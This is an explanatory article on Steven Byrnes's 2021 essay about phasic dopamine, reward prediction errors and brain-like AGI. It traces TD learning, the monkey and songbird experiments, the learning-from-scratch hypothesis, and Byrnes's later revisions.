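# Steven Byrnes's "Big Picture of Phasic Dopamine" and reward in brain-like AGI

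## The 2021 post and the theory of dopamine it starts from

*Big picture of phasic dopamine* is a long essay on the brain's reward signals that Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, published on the forum LessWrong in June 2021. Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. Its level in the brain drifts slowly but also rises and dips briefly, and neuroscientists call these brief changes phasic dopamine. Since the 1990s, the standard account has been that they carry a reward prediction error (RPE), which is the difference between how well things went and how well the animal expected them to go. Byrnes started from that account and argued that the brain needs more than one such signal. In his model, different regions learn from different dopamine signals, some of which are more like a teacher's corrections than a reward.

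Byrnes took a doctorate in physics at Berkeley and later worked at Draper, a non-profit laboratory near Boston, on projects including atomic clocks and navigation algorithms. He turned to AI safety in March 2021, three months before the post came out, and is now a research fellow at Astera, a non-profit institute. He wrote the post for both machine learning researchers and neuroscientists, and warned them to expect errors. He asked which inputs, apart from sensory data, guide the learning algorithm that he believes fills most of the human brain. The question interested him because of brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns and decides by principles similar to the brain's. If engineers one day build one, they will have to choose those inputs themselves, and their choice will shape what the system ends up wanting.

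Byrnes no longer stands by much of the post. In January 2023 he added a notice at the top saying that it contains "important errors" and that he was leaving the text unchanged for the historical record. When a reader asked what the errors were, he replied that practically everything he had written about neuroanatomy was at least partly wrong, that his diagrams of the central circuit were "pretty bad", and that he could not remember why he had ever believed his proposal for how the brain predicts reward. He mostly stood by his design arguments for why a brain would benefit from supervised learning (learning from a signal that specifies what the output should have been) and from several reward signals. He also kept the idea of learning from scratch, explained below. His series *Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, begun in 2022, replaces most of the post but leaves out the discussion of rewards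 meant for particular sub-circuits.

### Temporal difference learning

Richard Sutton developed temporal difference (TD) learning in the 1980s, partly with Andrew Barto. The algorithm handles rewards that may arrive long after the decisions that led to them. It uses two quantities, reward and value. Reward is the score for what is happening now. In Byrnes's model of the brain, an innate reward function computes this score from things like pain, sweetness and hunger. Value is a learned estimate of how much reward is still to come.

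A learner that wanted to check a value estimate directly would have to wait until all the reward had arrived. TD learning avoids the wait by checking each estimate against the one that follows it. Byrnes's example is a chess player who thinks a position is very bad and, one exchange of moves later, is in a very good one. The player can already think better of the earlier position, without waiting for the end of the game. The formula for the error is:

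RPE = (reward now) + (value now) − (previous value)

If the estimates were accurate, the previous value would on average equal the reward that just arrived plus the value that remains, and the error would average zero. When the error is not zero, the algorithm shifts the previous value by a fraction of the error. That fraction is the learning rate.

Suppose a light comes on, followed by a juice reward of 1. The learning rate is 0.5 and every value starts at 0. Nothing predicts the light, so the value just before it stays at 0. On the first trial, the error is 0 at the light and 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 at the juice. Half of the juice error is added to the light's value, which becomes 0.5. On the second trial, the error is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 at the light and 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 at the juice.

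| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| After long training | close to 1 | close to 0 |
| After long training, no juice | close to 1 | close to −1 |

The same formula gives the last row. When the juice is due, the learner gets no reward and expects none later, so the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

### The monkey recordings

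Almost all of the brain's dopamine neurons have their cell bodies in two neighbouring areas of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. In the 1980s and 1990s the neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz recorded from single dopamine neurons in these areas in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they responded to the light and no longer to the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell well below its normal rate when the juice should have come. This drop came more than a second after the light, with no other cue in between.

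Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, interpreted all three results as the error term of TD learning. Their equation differs from the one above mainly in a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The theory also fitted an older finding. A rat that has learned that a light predicts food learns nothing about a sound that experimenters later add to the light. On the TD account, the light already fully predicts the food, so there is no error from which the rat could learn about the sound.

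The fit depended on the assumption that the light was represented separately at every time step after its onset, with a separate adjustable weight for each step. The model needed this to predict when the juice was due. Schultz and colleagues conceded that virtually nothing was known about how a brain might represent a stimulus this way. Later work has nonetheless supported the wider idea. More than twenty years later, the review *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (Schultz, 2019) still attributed reward prediction errors to the majority of midbrain dopamine neurons, and *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reported mouse experiments that favour the TD version specifically.

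### Why Byrnes wanted more than this

Byrnes gave three reasons for thinking that simple TD learning leaves something out. The first is about how quickly dopamine responses change during training. In the table above, the errors at the light and the juice always add up to 1, so one grows exactly as fast as the other shrinks. In real dopamine responses, the response to the light grows faster than the response to the juice shrinks. As Byrnes worded it, this objection applies only to the two-step version of TD learning. Schultz and colleagues ran a simulation with more time steps, placing cues at steps 10 and 20 and reward at step 60. Their model learned the timing of the reward well before any response moved to the first cue. The response to the reward therefore changed before the response to the cue, which is the reverse of the order in animals. Adding time steps thus makes the mismatch worse,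 at least with this way of representing time.

His second reason was that dopamine neurons are not all alike. The 1997 paper had described their responses as relatively homogeneous and found that a puff of air to the hand or a drop of saline in the mouth did not set off the usual burst. Later work found more variety. By 2019 Schultz was listing slower and smaller changes related to movement, spatial choice and motivation alongside the prediction error, and wrote that the different signals "seem to defy a simple unifying concept". Some neurons also fire in response to unpleasant events. The significance of this is disputed. Schultz thinks many of these responses may reflect the physical force of the stimulus, or relief when it ends, and he sees no sign of a general signal for negative value. The variety mattered most to Byrnes because it is compatible with a brain that sends different training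 signals to different places.

The third reason is that dopamine affects what an animal does now as well as what it learns. Rats that have lost their forebrain dopamine stop looking for food and eventually starve, yet they will eat food placed in their mouths. Berke (2018), in *What does dopamine mean?*, adds that such rats still swim when put in cold water, and that patients immobile from a loss of dopamine may get up and run when a fire alarm sounds. The loss of dopamine therefore removes the willingness to make an effort but leaves the ability to move and the enjoyment of food intact.

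This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a pure learning theory can explain part of it. A brain without dopamine might behave as if it received a constant negative prediction error, and so gradually learn that nothing is worth doing. Such a theory has more trouble with experiments in optogenetics, in which researchers switch on chosen neurons with light. Berke reports that stimulating dopamine neurons made rats more likely to start work on a task within a couple of hundred milliseconds, which is too fast for a slow loss of learned values to explain. This result also counts against a popular compromise in which brief dopamine changes serve learning and the slow background level serves motivation. Byrnes thought phasic dopamine does both, and he suspected that the background level is little more than a rolling average of the brief changes.

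### Learning from scratch

Byrnes's explanation of the brain's several dopamine signals starts from a view of which parts of the brain they train. He had already argued that the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, learns from scratch. By this he meant that its outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance, and that it becomes useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. In the 2021 post he extended this claim to the whole telencephalon, the large division of the brain that also contains the hippocampus, the amygdala and the striatum (a structure that receives input from the cortex and much of the brain's dopamine). He compared learning from scratch to a deep neural network with random initial weights, which may have an elaborate architecture but produces garbage until it is trained, and to a memory system, which doesn't help a newborn because it has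 nothing stored yet.

Byrnes cites a figure of 87% for the telencephalon's share of human brain volume. He believes the cerebellum also learns from scratch, and including it brings the share of the brain that does so to "as much as 96%". The rest is essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem, which on this view must produce every useful thing an animal does before it has learned anything. Mice, for instance, apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run.

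Byrnes defended this high figure by pointing to the genome, whose information content he put at roughly one ten-thousandth of the brain's capacity. The comparison rules out a genome that specifies every connection one by one, but a compact genetic rule could still build useful circuits in many places at once. It is therefore better evidence that most of the brain's content is learned than that the cortex starts out useless. Byrnes wrote that he had not "dug (much) into the evidence" for or against the hypothesis, and was adopting it as a working assumption.

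He discussed the evidence in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022), an instalment of the later series, which he last revised in January 2026. There he lowered the estimate to "more than 90%", after removing the thalamus and the pallidum, a structure that receives the striatum's output. He also distinguished the hypothesis from two others that readers confuse with it. The learning rules, large-scale wiring and settings such as learning rates can all be innate, so learning from scratch does not mean starting from a blank slate. Nor does it mean that the environment alone determines what is learned. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song is good but has no instructions for producing one. The bird could learn its song by trial and error, and the song would still be instinctive in the ordinary sense.

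Byrnes cites evidence about newborns from a 2023 paper by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. Another argument comes from the cerebellum, where some 50 billion small neurons appear to mix their inputs randomly at the finest scale. If so, no gene can specify in advance what the next layer should do with the result. This argument is less secure for the cortex. A commenter familiar with the neuroscience objected that connections between cortical layers are not random, and that neurons in the visual cortex respond to lines of particular orientations even in animals whose eyelids experimenters have kept shut.

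Byrnes allows for learning before birth, and notes that waves of activity in the unopened eye could serve as training data. This is a fair answer to the eyelid experiments, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a useful circuit in a newborn is no longer evidence against it. He is confident mainly because he has spent years trying to explain facts about the brain under this assumption without getting stuck. Others would have to judge those explanations for themselves before sharing his confidence for that reason. Researchers in the field are divided, to the extent that they have a view at all. Byrnes counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a supporter, at least for the cortex, and expects strong disagreement from evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker.

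### The Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem

In *Two subsystems* (2022), the next instalment of the series, Byrnes named the two parts of the brain the Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem is everything that learns from scratch: the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum and some smaller structures. The Steering Subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and is mostly innate. It can also change with experience, but in narrow ways. For example, one circuit in the mouse hypothalamus roughly tracks how many fights the mouse has won and makes frequent winners more aggressive.

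The Steering Subsystem directly controls some responses, such as vomiting and goosebumps, and computes the reward and other training signals that shape the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes uses these signals to explain how animals with similar learning algorithms can behave so differently. A squirrel's brainstem might send a reward for burying nuts in autumn, while a human's might send one for gaining social status.

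Each subsystem also needs its own sensory processing. The visual cortex may well come to represent an expanding dark shape overhead. But because it learns from scratch, the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will do so, so it cannot wire them to an escape reflex. The Steering Subsystem instead uses the superior colliculus, a simpler visual system in the brainstem whose layout the genome can specify.

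In his Asterisk essay *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, Adam Marblestone, who commented on Byrnes's draft in 2021, calls the theory "far from validated in its details" but cites a finding consistent with it. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution had stored most of its specific instructions in those regions and left the rest of the brain to learn. The finding does not show that the cortex begins without useful content, because a few cell types could still form innate circuits.

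In Byrnes's account, concepts such as debt and popularity exist only in the Learning Subsystem, and the Steering Subsystem has no direct access to them. Yet people find both concepts highly motivating, so the Steering Subsystem's innate circuits must somehow receive usable information about thoughts in the Learning Subsystem.

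## Three kinds of dopamine signal for different parts of the brain

Part of Byrnes's answer in 2021 was a circuit that runs from the cortex through the striatum and pallidum to the thalamus, a hub deep in the brain, and back to the patch of cortex where it began. In 1986, anatomists had described many such loops running in parallel. *Big picture of phasic dopamine* combined this with later work by the neuroanatomist Larry Swanson, who found the same layered plan across almost the whole telencephalon. In Swanson's account, one part of the amygdala resembles cortex and another resembles striatum, and a small structure called the lateral septum is in effect the striatum of the hippocampus.

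### A toy model of the loop

In Byrnes's toy model, the cortex proposes a thought or an action, and the striatum estimates how good it is. The pallidum amplifies the proposals with high estimates and suppresses the rest, and the thalamus passes the result back to the cortex. A burst of dopamine makes a loop more active the next time the animal is in a similar situation, and a dip makes it less active.

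Suppose you walk past an alley and remember the new ice cream shop down it. The thought is welcome, so dopamine rises. In the cortex, this strengthens the link between seeing the alley and thinking of the shop. In the striatum, it raises the estimate attached to that thought, so the loop will amplify the thought more strongly next time. Byrnes admitted that the two changes are somewhat redundant. He compared the cortical change to learning a policy (a rule for what to do) and the striatal change to learning a value function.

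The striatum's estimate has to depend on context, since singing is fine in the shower and bad in a library. Byrnes takes his example from research on zebra finches, in which one brain area tracks the bird's place in the song and another represents the sounds it can make. Both send signals to Area X, the part of the striatum devoted to song, so the bird can learn that a sound is good at one moment of the song and bad at another. The striatum needs many neurons to evaluate every option in every context, but only one channel per option to pass on the results. This could explain why, in rats, about three million striatal neurons converge on 30,000 in the pallidum, the next stage of the loop.

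Byrnes later expressed more confidence in this convergence than in any other part of the model. A reader objected that the pallidum inhibits its targets, which makes it an odd amplifier. Byrnes replied that inhibiting an inhibitor can have an amplifying effect, but he also said that nobody should take the diagrams, which he had called "pretty bad", literally. In July 2024 he revised *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* (2022), an instalment of his later series, and cut most of its anatomy as incorrect. The revised text mentions the loops only in passing, as compatible with his newer account.

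### Three signals

The toy model doesn't specify what the dopamine signals. Byrnes proposed that different loops receive different signals, which he compared to what a teacher might write on a multiple-choice test. An overall grade corresponds to the error in overall reward. Separate grades for each page correspond to errors in local rewards, each meant for one circuit. A note that the answer to question 72 was D, not B, corresponds to a supervised signal.

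| Signal | Where it comes from | Where it goes in the 2021 model | What it trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in overall reward | Hypothalamus and brainstem, from pain, taste, hunger and probably hundreds of other inputs | Parts of the prefrontal cortex, and the hippocampus | Choices between competing needs, such as whether to go out in the rain |
| Error in a local reward | A circuit that judges one kind of performance | The loops that produce that performance | Skills such as singing or moving efficiently |
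| Supervised signal | Hypothalamus and brainstem circuits that work out afterwards which response was needed | Amygdala, medial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum | Involuntary responses such as flinching, sweating and salivating |

The argument for local rewards is that they are less noisy than a shared one. Byrnes imagines Han Solo firing the guns of the Millennium Falcon while Chewbacca steers. If they share one score, Han will sometimes shoot badly and still get a high score because Chewbacca flew well. The noise averages out eventually, but learning takes longer. The problem grows with the number of learners. If a hundred circuits share a score that is the sum of their performances, and those performances vary independently and equally, then for each circuit, 99% of the variance in the score comes from the other circuits.

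Machine learning researchers may object that systems usually end up performing best when overall performance is their only training signal. Byrnes answers that animals need to learn fast, even if they perform less well in the long run, because an animal that gets eaten can't try again as Pac-Man can. Artificial networks can also divide up credit automatically by backpropagation, which calculates how each connection contributed to an error. But backpropagation requires knowing how the error would change if the output changed, and a reward alone doesn't provide that information.

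One risk of local rewards is that a motor circuit rewarded for saving energy might learn to do nothing. Byrnes thought the cortex prevents this by proposing only movements that serve the animal's current plan. Much of the difficulty then lies in how the cortex makes these proposals, which his model doesn't explain.

A supervised signal is possible only when something in the brain can work out the right answer afterwards. If a projectile hits an animal on the head, the brainstem can infer that the animal should have flinched a moment earlier. No comparable circuit could specify the correct next move in a complicated plan. Byrnes therefore proposed supervised learning mostly for involuntary responses, though he was unsure exactly where the boundary lies.

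Supervised and reward learning also need different rules for changing synapses. Suppose a loop was silent just before a burst of dopamine. In reward learning, the burst means that whatever the animal was doing went well, so the silent loop should stay as it is or become less active in that situation. In supervised learning, the burst means that this loop should have fired, so it should become more active. According to the review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, dopamine in the striatum strengthens inputs that were active shortly before it arrived. That fits reward learning but doesn't rule out the supervised rule, which also strengthens recently active inputs. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to check whether dopamine strengthens a recently active input even when the receiving neuron has stayed silent.

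### Local rewards in songbirds

Of the three proposals, the one about local rewards has the best evidence, which comes from zebra finches. A young male memorises an adult's song and practises for weeks until his own song matches it. He gets no food for singing well, so the reward must come from some internal comparison.

In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016) made finches seem to hear themselves sing wrong notes, by playing a 50-millisecond snippet of sound over one syllable on a random selection of a little under half of its renditions. They recorded 125 neurons in the ventral tegmental area of 26 birds. In 17 of those neurons, firing fell by an average of 75% after a distorted syllable and rose by an average of 77% when the expected distortion didn't come. In ten birds, the researchers distorted one syllable about half the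 time and another about a fifth of the time. Firing rose by 67% when the first syllable was undistorted but by only 22% when the second was, as a prediction error should, because an undistorted rendition of the second syllable was less surprising.

The neurons didn't respond this way when the researchers played the same distorted songs to birds that weren't singing, so the birds were not just reacting to an unpleasant noise. The signal was also confined almost entirely to one pathway. Of the 14 neurons that the researchers could show projected to Area X, 13 carried the song error, compared with 4 of the remaining 111. Byrnes put particular weight on a later summary in *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* (Murdoch, Chen and Goldberg, 2018), which reports that under 15% of the region's dopamine neurons project to the song system.

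The experiment by Murdoch and colleagues is, if anything, better evidence for Byrnes's proposal than the recordings, though he cited the paper only for that summary. Flashes of strobe light made finches avoid a place but didn't make them avoid syllables they sang. Short bursts of noise made the birds avoid syllables that set off the noise, but come to prefer places where they heard it. The same noise thus punished singing and rewarded being in a place, and a single reward sent to the whole brain can't do both.

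These experiments relied on artificial disturbances, mostly in birds that already knew their song. In *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine in Area X as six young males, between 61 and 100 days old, learned their song naturally. The researchers scored each rendition of a syllable by how close it came to the bird's eventual adult version, compared with the previous 11 renditions. Dopamine rose significantly after the closest tenth of renditions for 24 of 25 syllables, and fell after the furthest tenth for all 25. The researchers also found the direction of acoustic change that went with high dopamine in one block of 150 renditions, and the song tended to move that way over the next several hundred.

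Kasdin and colleagues didn't manipulate dopamine in the young birds, so their data are correlational. Earlier experiments provide some causal evidence, because stimulating the same pathway in adult birds after they sang a syllable at a high pitch led them to sing it higher. Kasdin's study measured dopamine only in Area X, so it provides little evidence about whether other regions get a different signal. But together with the 2016 recordings, it is strong evidence that a local reward trains birdsong.

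The case for local rewards in ordinary movement is much weaker. Byrnes suggested that motor loops might receive errors about energy use, speed and strain. He cited Schultz's 2019 review, which reports varied dopamine changes during large movements but not during small, stereotyped ones. This fits his suggestion, since a stereotyped movement rarely uses more or less energy than expected. However, Byrnes had found no evidence on whether these signals go specifically to motor areas, and Schultz considers it unclear how prediction errors could produce them.

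### Supervised signals and aversive events

Byrnes's account of supervised signals requires many small zones, each controlling one response and receiving its own dopamine correction. There is good evidence for the zones. In 1967, researchers stimulated different parts of the amygdala in anaesthetised cats and produced sniffing, licking, salivation, urination and defensive behaviour, depending on the spot. But Byrnes wrote that he hadn't found "particularly great evidence for or against" the idea that each zone receives its own dopamine signal.

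Byrnes did have some suggestive evidence. In 2014, Lammel and colleagues described a group of "non-conventional" dopamine neurons with unusual electrical properties and firing patterns. They project to the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the basolateral amygdala, close to the places where Byrnes expected supervised learning. In 2021 he called the match "very encouraging", but in the revised *"Long-term predictor"* instalment he calls it intriguing and says he has no more specific story. The later reading seems better, because unusual firing patterns distinguish these neurons from others without showing what they signal.

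The other finding is from Verharen and colleagues, who in 2020 identified five regions where dopamine rises when something bad happens. Four of them, the medial prefrontal cortex, the ventral striatum and the two main divisions of the amygdala, are again the places where Byrnes had put supervised learning. If a mouse freezes in terror, a circuit that predicts freezing should receive a positive correction even though the event is bad for the mouse. But a general alarm signal sent to all four regions would produce the same result. A sharper test would compare neighbouring zones within one region during a fright. If Byrnes is right, the zone for freezing should receive extra dopamine and the zone for relaxing should not.

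Anatomy may prevent such a fine division. A single dopamine axon in the striatum branches through roughly a cubic millimetre of tissue, and the dopamine it releases spreads beyond the synapses. If axons in the amygdala branch as widely, neighbouring zones would receive each other's corrections. A commenter asked in 2021 how each dopamine axon could find its matching zone. Byrnes answered that chemical signals probably guide the growing axons, as they must elsewhere in the brain. His answer doesn't explain how the dopamine would stay within the right zone.

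Byrnes still holds a version of the idea, but he now assigns most of the striatum and similar structures to reward learning, including local rewards, and a smaller portion to supervised learning. That portion consists of parts of the amygdala, the lateral septum and the outer part of the nucleus accumbens, which is in the ventral striatum. It would contain dozens to hundreds of learned predictors for things like goosebumps and the stress hormone cortisol.

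### The tail of the striatum

The fifth region with aversion-related dopamine, the tail of the striatum, didn't fit the supervised account. In primates it forms a loop with the inferotemporal cortex, which recognises objects by sight. Byrnes suggested that this loop chooses what to look at and has its own local reward. Suppose an animal notices a lion almost hidden in the grass. This is frightening, so the circuits that plan the animal's behaviour receive a dip in dopamine. But the visual loop should receive a burst, because it successfully picked out the lion.

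Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a different dopamine signal in mice. The mice heard a cloud of tones and had to go left or right for a reward, depending on whether most of the tones were low or high. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. It hardly responded to reward and did not respond to the sounds. The researchers interpret this signal as an action prediction error, the difference between the action the animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action.

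Several results support this interpretation. The response shrank as the mice learned which way to go for each sound. It grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, which made the same movement less predictable. Rewards that were larger or smaller than expected didn't significantly change it. When the researchers stimulated dopamine release in the region as mice made a particular choice, the mice became more likely to repeat that choice after similar sounds. This bias didn't appear on the stimulated trials themselves but built up over the session, as learning would. Destroying the dopamine neurons that supply the region slowed learning and lowered the best performance the mice reached.

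A system that only repeats past actions can't learn which of them lead to reward. In simulations by Greenstreet and colleagues, a learner with only action prediction errors never mastered the task, while one with both action and reward prediction errors learned it faster than one with reward prediction errors alone. The animal first learns the right response from reward, and repetition then stores it as a stable habit.

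This result supports Byrnes's general claim that different regions learn from different dopamine signals, but it doesn't fit his categories well. An action prediction error isn't a local reward, because it doesn't measure how well things went. It has the form of a supervised signal, since it specifies a target output. But the target is whatever the animal just did, whereas Byrnes's supervised signals come from innate circuits that indicate what the animal should have done. Action prediction errors also train voluntary movement, which he had left out of supervised learning.

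The experiment also doesn't settle whether his attention account is wrong, because the mice were responding to sounds and Byrnes was explaining a visual loop. In monkeys, dopamine neurons that supply the corresponding region fire before eye movements towards the opposite side, or at sights that predict such movements. Greenstreet and colleagues interpret this as another action prediction error, but moving the eyes is also the main way a monkey directs its visual attention. In the tail of the striatum, the same mice also showed dopamine responses to threats, and these responses may come from a separate group of neurons. The aversion-related dopamine that Byrnes set out to explain therefore still needs an explanation.

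### Varied signals from a single reward

Dopamine neurons can also respond differently from one another without carrying different kinds of training signal. Byrnes at first counted a 2019 experiment by Engelhard and colleagues as evidence for supervised signals. Mice ran down a virtual corridor with towers on both sides and got water for turning towards the side with more towers. As they ran, some dopamine neurons responded to the mouse's position, others to the direction it was facing, and others to towers on one side, but nearly all of them responded similarly to the reward. Nathaniel Daw, a computational neuroscientist, persuaded Byrnes that this variety had a different cause, and Byrnes deleted most of his discussion of it.

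The feature-specific model offers such a cause. It treats the value of a situation as a sum of contributions from many features, such as the towers on the left or the distance travelled. Each dopamine neuron receives input about only some features and computes the error for its own share:

error in one channel = (reward now ÷ number of channels) + (channel's value now) − (channel's previous value)

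The channels add up to the standard reward prediction error. If a tower on the left raises the value in the left-tower channel, only the neurons in that channel fire. When water arrives, every channel gets an equal share of the reward, so all the neurons respond alike. The brain in this model still has one reward, and the neurons respond differently because they receive different information about it.

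The model also predicts that a neuron that responds to towers on the left should respond more strongly when the left side is already ahead, because another left tower then makes a correct choice more likely, whereas the same tower makes the outcome less certain if the left side is behind. A reanalysis of 303 neurons from the experiment found this pattern. A separate mouse study, *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories*, found visual signals in dopamine neurons that project to the dorsomedial striatum, which receives visual input. This is consistent with the model, though the signals could also come from the superior colliculus.

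The feature-specific model weakens any argument that infers several training signals directly from differences among dopamine neurons. It best explains differences between neighbouring neurons, but it can't easily explain why noise punishes a finch's singing but rewards its choice of place, or why dopamine in the tail of the striatum doesn't respond to reward. Those findings require signals that measure different things.

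Another possibility is that dopamine reports errors in many sorts of prediction. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine in two parts of the striatum while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, before either cue was linked to reward. In both regions, dopamine tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues and, later, errors in predicting reward. None of Byrnes's three signals includes errors about events that are neither good nor bad. The finding also counts against a simple scheme in which each region receives only one kind of signal.

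### Does the model rule anything out?

Byrnes once wrote that almost any correlation between a dopamine neuron and an animal's behaviour was probably consistent with his picture. A commenter replied that this was worrying. A good model should rule out some plausible firing patterns, and if a model fits every possible recording, no recording is evidence for it.

Byrnes conceded that the passage had problems. He said he had originally been arguing against the simple theory of the 1990s, in which one dopamine signal does one clear job, and that the mess of signals researchers find does count against that theory. But he agreed that hypotheses allowing dozens of signals are easy to invent, that many already exist, and that no serious researcher still believes the 1990s version. This concedes most of the objection, because evidence against a single signal then can't favour Byrnes's model over its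 current rivals.

His individual proposals are easier to test than the general picture. The local-reward proposal implied that signals about song errors go mainly to song circuits, and they do. The supervised proposal implies that neighbouring zones of the amygdala receive different corrections, and that dopamine can strengthen a loop that was silent when it should have fired. If experiments found neither, that would be strong evidence against the supervised proposal.

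Byrnes may have more detailed predictions, but he doesn't intend to publish them for their own sake. He says he has read a great deal about dopamine and the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum and pallidum, and has formed many opinions that he hasn't written down. He would explain them if an important point about AI safety depended on it. Otherwise, he thinks publishing them might help people build more capable AI without making it safer. This policy is reasonable given his view of the risks, but other researchers can't check the version of the theory he now believes.

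## How the brain predicts reward: the 2021 proposal and its replacement

In *Big picture of phasic dopamine* (2021), Byrnes proposed that the brain forecasts reward only about a second ahead and that no part of it does TD learning. In 2022 he replaced this proposal with one in which a circuit behaves much like TD learning.

### The 2021 proposal

In the 2021 version, the hypothalamus and brainstem compute a reward from what is happening now. Meanwhile, a supervised loop through the cortex and ventral striatum forecasts what that reward will be about a second later. When the moment comes, the brain subtracts the forecast from the reward, and dopamine carries the difference:

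error = (reward now) − (forecast of it made about a second ago)

Unlike the TD formula, this formula has no term for future value. Byrnes considered it closer to the Rescorla-Wagner theory of 1972, in which an animal learns from the difference between the reward it expected on a trial and the reward it got. In an interview by Middlebrooks (2024), *Vijay Namboodiri and Ali Mohebi on the evolving story of dopamine’s role*, the neuroscientist Vijay Namboodiri explains that Rescorla and Wagner treated each trial as a single moment, so their theory had trouble with sequences such as one cue, then another, then a reward. TD learning added time within the trial.

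Without TD learning, Byrnes needed another way to explain why dopamine neurons respond to a light that comes well before the juice, and the other parts of his model suggest one. Supervised learning trains the amygdala to trigger salivation when the light comes on. Salivation is a good sign for an animal that wants juice, so the hypothalamus and brainstem issue a reward at the light. Nothing predicted the light, so the forecast is zero and dopamine rises. By the time the juice arrives, the forecast loop has already predicted it, which cancels the response. If the juice doesn't come, the forecast is 1 but the reward is 0, so the error is −1.

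This reconstruction has two learning loops, one for salivation and one for the forecast, which can learn at different speeds. Suppose the salivation loop removes half of its remaining error on each trial and the forecast loop removes a quarter. These rates are illustrative, as is the assumption that the reward at the light equals the strength of the salivation signal.

| Trial | Light, TD learning | Juice, TD learning | Light, 2021 proposal | Juice, 2021 proposal |
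|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.42 |
| After long training | close to 1 | close to 0 | close to 1 | close to 0 |

In the last two columns, the response to the light grows faster than the response to the juice shrinks. The same happens in animals, which was one of Byrnes's reasons for doubting simple TD learning. The proposal is consistent with this observation but doesn't predict it, because the result depends entirely on the chosen learning rates. If the forecast loop learned faster, the response to the juice would shrink first.

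Byrnes saw other advantages in his proposal. When a reward arrives early, a simple TD learner still predicts it at the usual time and produces a dip then, which he said animals don't do. The cortex can take into account that the reward has already come when it makes its forecast. He also suggested two reasons why fully expected punishments still cause dips in dopamine. There may be a limit on how negative the forecast can go, or the brain may scale negative forecasts down, say to 90%. With that scaling, an expected punishment of −1 would still leave an error of −0.1. Byrnes thought this could be useful, because an animal on course for disaster should keep looking for another plan.

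The main drawback of the proposal is that nothing in it adds up future rewards. Byrnes answered that people are bad at this anyway, citing the peak-end rule, the finding that people judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. He also gave the example of a restaurant that serves good food but requires a frightening drive. After a few visits, the thought of going triggers predictions of both fear and tasty food, and the hypothalamus and brainstem can weigh one against the other. This explanation works for outcomes that produce a distinctive bodily response. It's much less clear how filling in a form could become worthwhile because of a benefit months away, and Byrnes acknowledged that the question needed more discussion.

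### PVLV and MOTIVATOR

Byrnes got the idea of rejecting TD learning from PVLV (Primary Value, Learned Value), a model that Randall O'Reilly and colleagues introduced in 2007 and Jessica Mollick and colleagues expanded in 2020. He also credits the 2020 version with the idea that the amygdala has separate zones for different outcomes, but he disagreed with that version on two points.

The first concerns how the amygdala is trained. PVLV has a single reward signal, although some reactions the amygdala controls go with good events and others with bad ones. Mollick and colleagues handle this by giving different zones of the amygdala different dopamine receptors, which fixes in advance whether each reaction is a good or bad sign. Byrnes objected that the same reaction can be either. Salivating in anticipation of salt is a good sign when an animal lacks salt and a bad sign when it has just eaten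 too much. Mollick told him that in her model, information about the body's state can reach the ventral striatum through the hypothalamus and prefrontal cortex. Byrnes thought the learning would still go wrong, unless he was missing something.

Byrnes's model also differs from PVLV in what lies between the amygdala and the dopamine neurons. In PVLV, dopamine depends fairly directly on activity in the telencephalon. Byrnes puts the hypothalamus and brainstem in between, so that innate circuits can interpret each learned prediction in light of what the body needs. Mollick and colleagues found it odd that the amygdala doesn't project to the lateral habenula, a small structure whose output makes dopamine neurons pause. Byrnes expected this, because in his model the amygdala's signals go to the hypothalamus and brainstem first.

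MOTIVATOR, which Stephen Grossberg and colleagues published in 2007, is closer to Byrnes's proposal. The hypothalamus computes reward with help from the amygdala, the prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum predict it, and the model subtracts one from the other. The model can also make food attractive to a hungry animal and unattractive to a full one. However, its amygdala has to learn categories that describe patterns of activity in the hypothalamus. In Byrnes's model, the amygdala has the much simpler job of activating channels that the genome has already assigned to flinching, salivating and so on.

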